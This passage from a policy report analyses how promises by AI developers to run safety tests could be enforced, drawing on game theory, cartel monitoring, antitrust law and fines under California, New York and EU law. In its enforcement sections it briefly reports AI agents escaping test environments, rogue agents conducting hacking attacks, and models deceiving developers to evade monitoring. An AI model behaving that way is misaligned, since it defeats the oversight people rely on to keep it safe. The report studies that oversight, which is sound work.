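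A rival's unsafe choice was the most reliable predictor that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. In the fullest statistical model, it raised the odds by about 80% for a player who had just chosen safely and was level in the race. For such a player, a 50% chance of choosing unsafely would rise to about 65%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same human data with a different method, comparing five possible predictors of an unsafe choice. The rival's previous choice accounted for 48% of the model's explanatory weight. This agrees with the first analysis but does not independently confirm it, because the participants were the same.

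The threat of retaliation therefore seems real, at least among people playing for small stakes. But it did not prevent unsafe play. Pham and colleagues report that 56% of participants' choices over the first five rounds were unsafe, although each player could see everything the other had done. The game's design partly explains this, since two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones, and the only downside is the risk to the prize. In the running example, by contrast, developers lose when they all skip the tests.

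Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of the two hypotheses they registered in advance. Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about rivals came from later, exploratory analysis and, as they acknowledge, do not establish cause and effect. The findings also do not show why a player copies an unsafe rival, who may be copied out of a wish to punish or a fear of losing. Only players who would punish a rival even when it leaves them worse off are dependable enforcers.

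The finding that people copy unsafe choices gives regime designers reason to worry about false alarms. If executives react as these players did, a mistaken report that one company skipped its tests could lead a rival to actually skip its own.

### When one developer may win for good

Rivals can punish a developer only if there is a later cycle. If everyone knew that the tenth cycle would be the last, everyone would skip the tests in it, because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Behaviour in the ninth could then not affect what happened in the tenth, so everyone would skip in the ninth too, and so on back to the first.

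In practice nobody knows which cycle will be the last, and this uncertainty preserves some of the threat of punishment. If each cycle has a probability h of being the last, a developer should multiply its discount factor δ by 1 − h. For a patient developer with a δ of 0.95, an h of 10% gives an effective δ of about 0.86. That is above the 0.78 needed when only the flagged developer is punished, but below the 0.87 needed when any flag ends cooperation among twelve developers. An h of 20% gives an effective δ of 0.76, which is too low for either rule to work.

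A decisive cycle would also raise the reward for skipping tests. If g were 8 instead of 4, the threshold under individual punishment would rise from 0.78 to 0.88. A higher chance that the race will end and a larger final prize therefore both weaken deterrence, and they are likely to occur together.

Deterrence depends on what developers believe, so a company that wrongly expects its next model to settle the race is as hard to deter as one that expects this correctly. A company that expects to lose permanently also has no future cooperation to protect.

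Askell and colleagues think the case that the race has a definite end is speculative. They suggest that AI development may instead be a perpetual race in which companies keep trying to stay ahead, so rivals would still have chances to retaliate. But they note research finding that such races tend to end with one company firmly in the lead. The further ahead that company is, the less reason it has to give up safety for speed, so a dominant developer might keep testing without any threat from rivals. The most dangerous period would be just before that, when several companies are close together and each thinks the next release could decide the outcome. In that period, a penalty that begins in the following cycle would come too late, so any effective check would have to delay the release until the developer had completed its tests.

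## When each developer holds different evidence about the others

The calculations for punishment by rivals assumed that every developer sees the same flags, even if some are wrong. In practice, rivals often learn about each other separately. One company may hire an engineer from a competitor, another may notice an odd weakness in that competitor's model, and a third may hear nothing. Economists call it private monitoring when each player sees different evidence and does not know what the others have seen.

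### Why one developer's suspicion is not enough

Suppose developer B thinks there is a 5% chance that developer A skipped a test. Each rival independently has a 30% chance of noticing a real skip and a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting A if A ran the test. If B becomes suspicious, it should use Bayes' rule to raise its estimate from 5% to about 61%. But B should put the chance that developer C is also suspicious at only about 19%, because C would probably have missed the breach even if it happened.

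If B punishes A by skipping its own tests, C may notice B skipping without knowing why and conclude that B broke the agreement first. B is safer waiting for C to act, but C may be waiting too. If A can foresee this hesitation, it has little to fear from skipping its tests.

When evidence is private, punishment is hardest to coordinate when the agreement is working. If B is confident that everyone tests, it should attribute its suspicion to error. The chance that C made the same error is only about 1%, so B would expect to punish alone. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, cartel members can punish a fall in price that they know is innocent, because they have all seen it and expect one another to respond.

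### Secret price cuts

The standard example of this problem is in Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). A group of firms agrees to charge a high price, but any firm that secretly offers some customers a discount will earn more. Its rivals see only their own sales, so each has to judge whether it has lost more customers than chance would explain.

In Stigler's model, a firm suspects a rival if its own losses of regular customers are more than one standard deviation above average and the rival's share of those customers is also one standard deviation above its usual level. Chance alone would produce this combination about 10% of the time.

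Even with such a sensitive rule, in a market with ten sellers and 100 buyers, where 90% of buyers normally return to their regular seller, a cheat can take enough customers from each rival to raise its sales by 5.4% without arousing suspicion, or by about 50% across all nine rivals. If the nine pooled their figures, the limit would fall to about 29%. Stigler warns that pooling becomes expensive as more firms join, and that a member of the pool may itself be cutting prices.

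He also points out that buyers sometimes invent low offers from one seller to get a discount from another, so some evidence of cheating is false. The exception is when a government opens sealed bids in public. Every seller then sees the same prices, so he calls this system "the ideal instrument" for detecting price cuts.

A skipped safety test leaves rivals even less evidence than a secret discount does. Skipping the test may help a developer release its model sooner and win customers, but its rivals would see the same loss of business if the developer had built a better model.

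### What communication can do

Developers could remedy this by telling each other what they have seen. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) study firms in Stigler's situation, where those with low sales may suspect a price cut while others do not. They prove folk theorems by constructing equilibria in which the firms voluntarily report their observations. Once the reports are public, every firm has the same record, so they can all respond at the same time.

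But the developers need a reason to report honestly. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, notes that a player will not want to trigger a sanction that also hurts it. In the running example, a developer that reports a rival's breach could lower its own payoff from 10 to 6. With at least three players, the group may be able to detect a breach without hearing from everyone, and Compte proves a folk theorem for that case. With two players, he shows only that they can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. He also finds that players can avoid some of the payoff they lose to deterrence by delaying their reports.

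Communication is not always necessary in theory. Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2011) shows that a folk theorem generally holds without it if each player can receive enough different signals. But folk theorems describe what becomes possible as the discount factor, δ, approaches 1, so a developer with a δ of 0.8 or 0.9 may not be patient enough for the result to apply.

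### Why reports that nobody can check still help

In a 2016 paper on communication and collusion, Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna instead kept δ fixed and asked whether talking makes cooperation possible when it otherwise would not be. In their model, two firms set prices in secret and each sees only its own sales. As long as both charge the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together. If one secretly cuts its price, their sales move together less closely.

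The firms then report their sales to each other, and nobody can verify the figures. An honest firm can expect its figure to be consistent with its rival's. A firm that has cut its price can lie about its sales, but to lie convincingly it has to predict its rival's report, and it can no longer do that well from its own sales. Comparing the reports can therefore expose a cheat, even though neither report is evidence by itself.

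The 2016 result relied on a particular statistical distribution of sales and on the two firms being alike. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, drop both assumptions and allow any number of players. They prove that for any high but fixed δ, there are situations in which players do better with communication than they could in any equilibrium without it. Two conditions matter:

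1. Each player's own evidence is too noisy to reveal a breach.
2. The players' evidence is strongly correlated when everyone keeps the agreement, and less so when someone breaks it.

If a breach made the evidence more closely correlated, communication would not help.

Awaya and Krishna mention another case that is closer to safety testing than price-fixing is. Several people each get a reading of the same unknown fact, and those who make an effort get a more accurate one. Their readings therefore agree more often when everyone makes the effort.

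*Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) gives a numerical example with two players. Each receives signals at the same rate whatever the other does, so neither can tell from its own signals whether its partner is cooperating. But their signals differ ten times as often when one of them defects. Without communication, both always defect and earn 0. If they can report their signals, each can earn about 0.89, compared with 1 for perfect cooperation. The calculation assumes that players can change their behaviour almost continuously, whereas AI developers release major models only a few times a year.

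### An illustration with two developers

Suppose two developers test the same model for the same dangerous capability and report the risk as high or low. For illustration, assume that high and low results are equally likely and that honest reports agree 90% of the time. A developer that skipped the test has to guess, and its guess agrees with the other report 50% of the time. To prevent copying, each developer publishes a hash of its report combined with a random string before either reveals its report. If the reports differ, the developers stop cooperating.

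The alarm rate for the pair is then 0.1 when both test and 0.5 when one skips. With the running example's payoffs, the threshold formula for punishment by rivals gives

δ ≥ 4/[4 × 0.9 + 4 × (0.5 − 0.1)], or about 0.77.

A developer that did run the test has a strong reason to report the result honestly. If it saw a high risk and reported a low one, the chance of a mismatch would rise from 10% to 90%. At a δ of 0.9, this would reduce its expected future payoffs by about 15, more than it earns in a cycle. It might still lie if the model was its own and reporting a high risk would keep the model off the market for several cycles.

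But the arrangement is fragile because two honest developers would have a mismatch about once every ten cycles. They could reduce false alarms by comparing ten tests in each cycle and raising the alarm only if at least four results differ. If errors on different tests are independent, the chance of an alarm in each cycle falls to 1.3% when both developers run every test and rises to 83% when one guesses every result. Delayed reporting helps in a similar way because the developers gather more evidence before anyone acts on it.

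| Situation (illustrative) | Alarm rate if both test | Alarm rate if one skips | Lowest δ that deters skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, as described above | 10% | 50% | 0.77 |
| The skipper guesses correctly 70% of the time | 10% | 30% | 0.91 |
| The skipper guesses correctly 80% of the time | 10% | 20% | None below 1 |
| Honest reports agree only 70% of the time | 30% | 50% | None below 1 |
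| Ten tests, with an alarm after four mismatches | 1.3% | 83% | 0.55 |

With these payoffs, the scheme can work only if skipping tests more than doubles the alarm rate. Even the version with ten tests is weak against a developer that skips a few. If the developer ran eight and guessed the results of the other two, the alarm would go off in only about 7% of cycles.

The scheme also fails if developers can make the same guess without testing. If every earlier model in a family was low-risk, a developer that skips the tests can report "low" for the next one and will usually match an honest rival. The scheme therefore needs tests whose results are hard to predict, which may exclude some of the most important tests. If few models cross a threshold for biological weapons, for example, "low" would nearly always be a good guess.

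Honest developers can also disagree because one updated its model after sending a copy to its rival, or because the two gave the model different tools. If honest developers agreed only 75% of the time or less, no amount of patience would deter skipping tests. To prevent such disagreements, both developers would need to test a version with the same hash and use the same settings.

Collusion is harder to prevent. If the two developers agree to skip the test and both report "low", their reports will match every time, and their record will look better than an honest pair's.

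A third tester lets the group see which report is the odd one out. If the testers' errors are independent, a lone skipper is the odd one out 45% of the time and an honest developer 5% of the time. The group can then punish only that developer, which lowers the threshold to about 0.74. But two of the three could still agree on a false answer and make the honest one look guilty.

### How cartels checked their members' reports

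Real cartels have relied on reports like these. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes several, drawing mainly on European Commission decisions. In the early 1990s, the five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on how much each would sell. Every month they gave their sales figures to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest of them, who compiled a "scorecard" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

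This gave companies a reason to under-report their sales. Cheil, another member, said it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose worldwide quota for 1992 was 73,500 tons, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." So the company that compiled everyone's figures was falsifying its own, which is the danger Stigler had described. Even so, Harrington and Skrzypacz judge that the cartel was largely successful.

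The citric acid producers had a similar arrangement and also hired independent Swiss auditors to check the reported sales. Their actual production stayed very close to the plan. However, Hoffmann-La Roche, a cartel member, collected the reports and added its own figure after seeing the other four. This was a weakness because, in a scheme that depends on matching reports, the last member to report can copy the others.

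Harrington and Skrzypacz also explain why a firm might report honestly when higher sales mean a larger payment to its rivals. If the firms knew total demand, they could add up the reports and see that someone had lied, though not who. Total demand is uncertain in real markets, but Harrington and Skrzypacz show that honest reporting can still be an equilibrium if demand does not vary too much. The payments also let a cartel correct an imbalance without a price war. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, finds that unverifiable sales reports can help a cartel in this way even if the true figures later become public.

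The equivalent for AI developers would be a payment to the others, or into a common fund, after a suspicious report. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 had such a fund, and countries paid four dollars into it for each ton they produced over their quota. A payment would be much safer for the public than a punishment in which rivals stop testing. But steel output can be measured in tons, whereas developers would first have to agree on how much to pay for a mismatch.

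### Cross-testing between AI developers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could complete the tests.

The exercise showed that direct competitors can give each other useful access, but it was not designed to detect skipped tests. The models were already publicly available, so the results could not show what either company had done before release. The companies also ran different tests on different models, so no two reports could be compared in the way the illustration requires.

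A proper cross-check would require both companies to run the same test on the same unreleased model and reveal their results simultaneously. That would give each a look at its rival's next product, perhaps weeks before launch. An enclave could protect the model's weights, but the model's answers would still show a competitor how capable it was. The companies could avoid this by comparing results on a model that is already public, but a match would then show only that both had tested that model, not whether they had tested their unreleased ones.

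Developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This information can help a company defend its products, and a warning about a capability may prompt others to test for it. But a member could share useful warnings and still skip the tests it promised to run.

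The Forum could collect sealed test reports and announce only whether they match. Since its members fund it, outsiders might doubt its independence, as they would with an auditor that depends on its clients. The lysine cartel suggests that, at a minimum, no participating company should handle the others' reports.

### Antitrust limits

The same exchanges of information that would help developers enforce safety promises could also help them fix prices. Cartels have often used trade associations, where rivals meet and share information, and American authorities have brought several cases against such associations. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) reports that antitrust authorities regard exchanges of individual firms' costs, prices or sales as anticompetitive, because they let competitors monitor each other closely. Exchanging aggregate figures, perhaps through a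 third party, is legal, on the reasoning that collusion is difficult if firms cannot tell which of them cut its price.

An aggregate report might show that one of twelve developers had probably skipped a safety test, but not which one. The developers would then have to punish everyone or no one, and collective punishment works badly in a large group. To punish only the developer that skipped the test, they would need the kind of company-level information that worries antitrust authorities.

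Exchanging test results may be less of a concern than exchanging prices or sales figures. But results for an unreleased model could reveal its abilities and launch date, and an agreement to delay a release until the results match would limit competition more directly. Developers also could not count on a safety justification, because in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

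Arguing that the reports are only unverifiable talk would not resolve antitrust concerns either. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that antitrust authorities may need to be careful about such messages too, since they can be enough to sustain cooperation between rivals.

Developers could reduce the legal risk by sending their reports to an independent body that keeps release dates and commercial details confidential. The body could tell each developer only whether its own report matched, and give a regulator the names of developers suspected of skipping tests. Rivals would then lack the information to punish a skipper themselves, so deterrence would depend on what the regulator did with the names. In the United States, developers can also ask the Justice Department how it would view a proposed arrangement before they start.

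## Legal penalties compared with punishment by rivals

A legal fine falls on a single developer, and nobody has to skip a safety test to impose it. But like punishment by rivals, a fine deters only if somebody notices the breach. It also has to be large compared with what the developer gains by skipping the test.

### How large a fine has to be

Let G be the money a developer gains by skipping a test, and P the fine. A developer that skips pays the fine with probability q, the detection rate, so it expects to gain G − qP. A developer that tests pays with probability f, the false-alarm rate, so it expects to lose fP. Testing is at least as good as skipping if

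−fP ≥ G − qP, which means (q − f)P ≥ G.

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 30% and there are no false alarms. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which deters only violations that would gain the developer less than $300,000. The European Union can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion, enough to deter violations that would gain it up to about $360 million. A false-alarm rate of 1% lowers these limits to $290,000 and $348 million.

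Both limits are high estimates because they assume that every flag leads immediately to the maximum fine. If the authorities fined only half of the flagged developers, the limits would halve. If the fine arrived four release cycles later and the developer's discount factor, δ, was 0.9, the European limit would fall from $360 million to about $236 million.

In the running example, also with illustrative numbers, a developer gains 4 by skipping. If q is 30% and f is 1%, the fine would have to be about 13.8, which is more than the 10 a developer earns in a cycle when everyone tests. If that 10 stood for a year's turnover, a 3% fine would be only 0.3, which would be too small to deter skipping by itself even if detection were certain.

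### What each authority has to prove

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 101 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 for fines |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who brings the case | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General | The European Commission |
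| Who decides | A court | A court | The Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| What the authority must show | The developer did not follow its own framework | The developer did not follow its own framework | The developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently |

SB 53's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The clause on failing to follow a framework does not mention intent, so the Attorney General seems to need to prove only what the framework required and that the developer did not do it. That can still be hard when the framework's wording is vague.

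Under the law, a developer can defend a false statement about its compliance by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This defense could help a company that had misread its own ambiguous framework, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

One skipped test could produce several violations. The developer would have failed to follow its framework, and it might also have published an incomplete report on the model and falsely claimed to have complied. Three maximum fines would deter gains of up to $0.9 million if q is 30%. But SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, and a court might treat all three as one.

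The law also gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and a justification for it. A developer could apparently release a model under a new rule before the public had seen the rule. The Attorney General would then have to establish when the company made the change. A developer that redacts a published document has to keep the redacted information for five years, which could help investigators.

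New York's penalties originally went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, but an amendment cut both limits by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At a q of 30%, the original maximum fine for a first violation would have deterred violations that gained a developer up to $3 million, which is still little for a large AI company. The final law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. Like SB 53, it leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, so a customer or rival cannot use it to sue.

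New York's new oversight office may matter more than the state's fines. Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, the office can write rules that require developers to report or publish more. It could use them to require an entry for every promised test, including those a developer did not run. The office recovers its costs from large developers, which must also file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. But the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid charges.

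The European fine is far larger but requires more proof and procedure. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to find intent or negligence, send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to respond in writing and lets it see the evidence against it, with some protection for confidential material.

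The Commission also has an advantage over the American states, because it can impose the same maximum fine on a developer that withholds information or gives misleading answers. If the Commission asks for the record of a test that the developer skipped, the developer has to admit that there isn't one or risk a second fine for hiding that.

The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model. It can demand access to the model's weights and to everything the developer's own employees can use. With that access, the Commission could run a missing test itself, but the result would not show whether the developer had run the test before release.

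### Enforcement by the end of 2026

No fine under SB 53 or Article 101 is publicly known as of early December 2026. California's case against OpenAI relies on the state's older and broader Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

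The state has not explained why it chose that law, but SB 53 may have been a poor fit. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face may not have triggered either duty.

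SB 53 is also vulnerable to federal action because its text gives way to any federal law that overrides it. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order is not a statute, but Congress could pass one that overrides the states' laws.

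The European Commission's AI Office began with formal requests for information about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first of these to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including Chinese companies, but Mondaq links that number to a separate set of requests about copyright and training data. Receiving a request does not show that a company broke the law.

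On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen acknowledged that companies had been reporting incidents, but said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said a formal investigation could follow. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* already calls the questions an investigation.

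According to the same article, some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, a reading that could limit these powers. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. A developer that skips a test and then releases its model in Europe cannot use the lawyers' argument as a defence, but the argument could matter for a model that the company uses only in-house.

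Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may deter developers more than a higher maximum fine would, because the Commission can already impose large fines and its main difficulty is finding out what happened.

### Deception, procurement, insurance and market access

A developer that lies about its tests may also break consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of overstating how well it encrypted calls. Zoom paid no fine but agreed to have outsiders assess its security every two years.

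The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company then breaks the resulting order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, to settle claims that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

Deception law can cover promises that a developer leaves out of its legally required framework. For example, Anthropic's voluntary policy is separate from the document it wrote to comply with SB 53, but a false claim to have followed the voluntary policy could still mislead customers. A developer that says nothing about a skipped test would be harder to pursue, because the FTC can treat an omission as deceptive only if it shows that the silence gave consumers a false impression.

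Governments can also require testing in their contracts. A developer that knowingly made a false certification to the US government that it had tested a model could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, and whistleblowers can receive a share of the money. The government can also bar a dishonest contractor from new contracts, usually for up to three years. However, the value of the contracts limits this threat. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is about half a percent of turnover for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion.

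An insurer could require proof of testing before it agrees to cover a developer. Insurers already ask companies about their defences against hackers, and a company that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login safeguard, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. But the largest AI developers may be able to do without insurance. Insurers also have little reason to insist on tests for catastrophes that their policies exclude, since they wouldn't have to pay those claims.

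Losing market access can cost a developer more than a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the European Commission gained the power to restrict models. It can do this before a full investigation, but only if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the initial evidence points to a breach. A developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, would lose about $830 million in revenue for each month off that market.

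American states can ask courts for similar orders. Florida's Attorney General has sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight, according to the Tom's Hardware article *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

Contracts, insurance and market access can also shift the burden of proof to the developer. An authority has to prove a breach before it can fine a developer, but a buyer, insurer or regulator can demand evidence of testing in advance and refuse any developer that does not provide it. This may stop a developer that skipped a test before it can benefit from doing so.

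### Five methods compared

Public scrutiny, verifiable disclosure and audits are mainly ways to find breaches, while rivals and legal authorities mainly punish them. The entries below are rough judgements.

| | Public scrutiny | Verifiable disclosure | Audit | Punishment by rivals | Legal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches seen | Missing results, changed rules, some late tests | Missing or altered results, if the developer had to register the test | Skipped, partial and hidden tests, unless staff forge records | Few, without help from the other methods | Breaches of legal duties, once investigators can demand documents |
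| False alarms | Common, because silence has innocent causes | Rare, mostly technical failures | Rare, if the developer can correct errors | Likely, and more frequent in large groups | Rare, because the accused can reply and appeal |
| Delay | Days to months after release | Little, if results are due before release | Weeks to months | At least one release cycle | Months to years |
| Cost | Low | Extra computing and secure hardware | About $1 million or more for a moderately thorough audit | Low until someone retaliates, then high | High for both sides |
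| Whom one must trust | The watchdog, the developer's documents and any insider | The chip maker or the proof software, and whoever chose the tests | The auditor and whoever pays it | Competitors, who gain from accusing each other | Prosecutors, regulators and courts |
| Who is hurt by the sanction | The developer, through its reputation | Nobody, until someone acts on the evidence | The developer, if the auditor publishes the findings | All developers, and the public if rivals stop testing | The developer's owners, and its customers if they lose access |

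Rivals have an advantage over the law because they can act without proving anything in court. But when they retaliate by skipping their own tests, they harm people who had no part in the breach. A fine falls mainly on the developer, so legal penalties are the better sanction when a court or regulator can obtain the evidence. Rivals are more useful as a source of information, since they may notice something odd and can report it to a regulator with the power to investigate.

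### Combining detection and sanctions

Better evidence makes every sanction more effective. The table applies the threshold for punishment by rivals to three levels of monitoring, under the rule that any flag ends cooperation permanently. It also includes a fine of 2, which is half the gain from skipping. All the numbers are illustrative.

With the fine, the gain from skipping once falls from 4 to 4 − (q − f)P. The surplus from joint testing rises from 4 to 4 + (q − f)P, because developers that stop testing after a flag would also risk fines.

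| Monitoring | Lowest δ, 5 developers, no fine | Lowest δ, 5 developers, fine of 2 | Lowest δ, 20 developers, no fine | Lowest δ, 20 developers, fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 30%, f = 1% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| q = 70%, f = 1% | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| q = 70%, f = 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

With five developers, most of the improvement comes from catching more breaches. With 20, cutting false alarms also helps a lot, because the chance of at least one false accusation per cycle falls from about 18% to about 2%.

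The fine also helps more when detection is good. It lowers the threshold by at most 0.07 when q is 30%, but by about 0.2 when q is 70%. A fine of 2 alone would not outweigh the gain of 4 in any of the three rows, so here it works only when combined with the threat of punishment by rivals.

A second check is one way to reach the lowest false-alarm rate. Suppose auditors flag 78% of developers that skip tests and 5% of those that do not. A regulator then investigates each flag, confirming 90% of the correct ones and 2% of the false ones. The combined detection rate is 0.78 × 0.90, or about 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Rivals would have to wait for the regulator before retaliating, which weakens the threat. But a published finding would give them all the same evidence, so none would have to wonder what the others had seen.

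Fines can also undermine punishment by rivals. In the running example, a developer whose rivals all skip testing earns 6 by skipping and 4 by testing. If the expected fine for skipping, (q − f)P, exceeds 2, the developer would rather test even when its rivals skip, so its threat to punish a breach by stopping its own tests is no longer believable. But the fine alone deters a first breach only if (q − f)P is at least 4. If (q − f)P is between 2 and 4, rivals would need a different punishment, such as excluding the offender from shared research.

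Detection and sanctions cannot replace each other because the deterrent is their product, (q − f)P. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate above its own published limit, anyone could see the problem in the model's documentation. But the promise was voluntary and no fine followed, so q was high but P was almost zero. The law on drug trials did set fines for missing results, but the regulator had not imposed any, so P was again close to zero in practice.

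A huge fine does not make up for poor evidence. If q were 2% and f were 1%, it would take a fine of 400 to deter a gain of 4. An honest developer would then pay an average of 4 per cycle in fines for breaches it had not committed.

### Fines as a cost of doing business

Gallagher argues that SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million does little to deter large AI companies, and compares it with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and Anthropic's annual revenue of nearly $20 billion, figures that are already out of date. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Gallagher is right about the fine itself, because even if California caught every breach, a $1 million fine would not deter a company that gained $2 million by skipping a test.

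A lawsuit can harm a company beyond the fine by exposing internal documents, occupying senior staff and worrying customers. A court's finding could also support a later claim by a government buyer. These harms may be why OpenAI responds publicly to accusations under SB 53. But nobody has measured them, and they would be smaller for a company whose customers do not care about safety.

A better solution is to tie the penalty to the gain. If q is 30% and f is 1%, the penalty has to be about 3.4 times the gain. But regulators will rarely know how much a company gained by skipping a test. They could instead delay the release until the developer has run the test, which removes much of the gain without anyone having to estimate it.

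Slowing a company down after it has pulled ahead may not stop it from winning. In Bova and colleagues' model, regulators reduce an unsafe company's speed rather than fining it. An unsafe company slowed to half the speed of a safe rival still wins the race a third of the time.

### Developers outside the jurisdiction

An authority can fine only companies its laws cover. The European Commission says the EU's rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A foreign developer that wants American and European customers therefore cannot avoid these laws by keeping its offices elsewhere.

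A developer can avoid EU fines by staying out of the EU market. If a developer with a turnover of $40 billion made only 2% of its sales in the EU, it would earn $800 million there and risk a fine of up to $1.2 billion (3% of its turnover), so it might prefer to leave. European customers would lose the product, but the developer could go on skipping tests, and a cyberattack using its model could still reach Europe.

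Legal penalties are even harder to enforce for models that anyone can download. Arab48 notes that an open licence does not exempt a developer from the EU's safety duties for the most capable models. But a ban on further distribution would not delete the copies that people already have, and a small foreign developer may have no European assets from which to collect a fine. In that case, only measures that the developer's own government takes or agrees to are effective.

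This is a good reason to seek international agreement, but a weaker argument against acting alone. All the developers in the disputes over skipped tests and missing results sell to customers in the United States, and most also operate in Europe, so domestic penalties can change what they do. But careful companies, like the developer that earns 4 for testing alone, could lose business to foreign rivals that skip tests.

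### Penalties that discourage candour

Much of the evidence about broken promises comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. Lawyers who expect a fine for every admission will advise a company to publish less, and may also advise it to promise less so that it has fewer promises to break.

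A lower fine for companies that report themselves could reduce the first problem. If a developer that says nothing has a 30% chance of paying the full fine, it would do better to confess whenever the reduced fine is below 30% of the full one. For a full fine of $1.2 billion, that means less than $360 million. Setting the reduced fine just below that amount would preserve nearly all of the deterrent, because a developer that skipped a test would expect to pay almost as much as before. The offer would have to end once an investigation began, or developers could wait to see whether anyone noticed.

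SB 53 and the RAISE Act already base fines on the severity of the violation, and the Commission must consider its nature, gravity and duration. None of the three guarantees a smaller fine for confessing, so a company deciding whether to admit a missed test cannot know how large the fine would be. Regulators could publish a fixed discount for confessing, and could require correction instead of imposing a penalty when a test was only a few days late.

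Developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, so a higher fine would make ambitious promises riskier and encourage companies to promise less, even with a discount. If legislators raise the fines, they also need to set a minimum list of tests that every framework must include.
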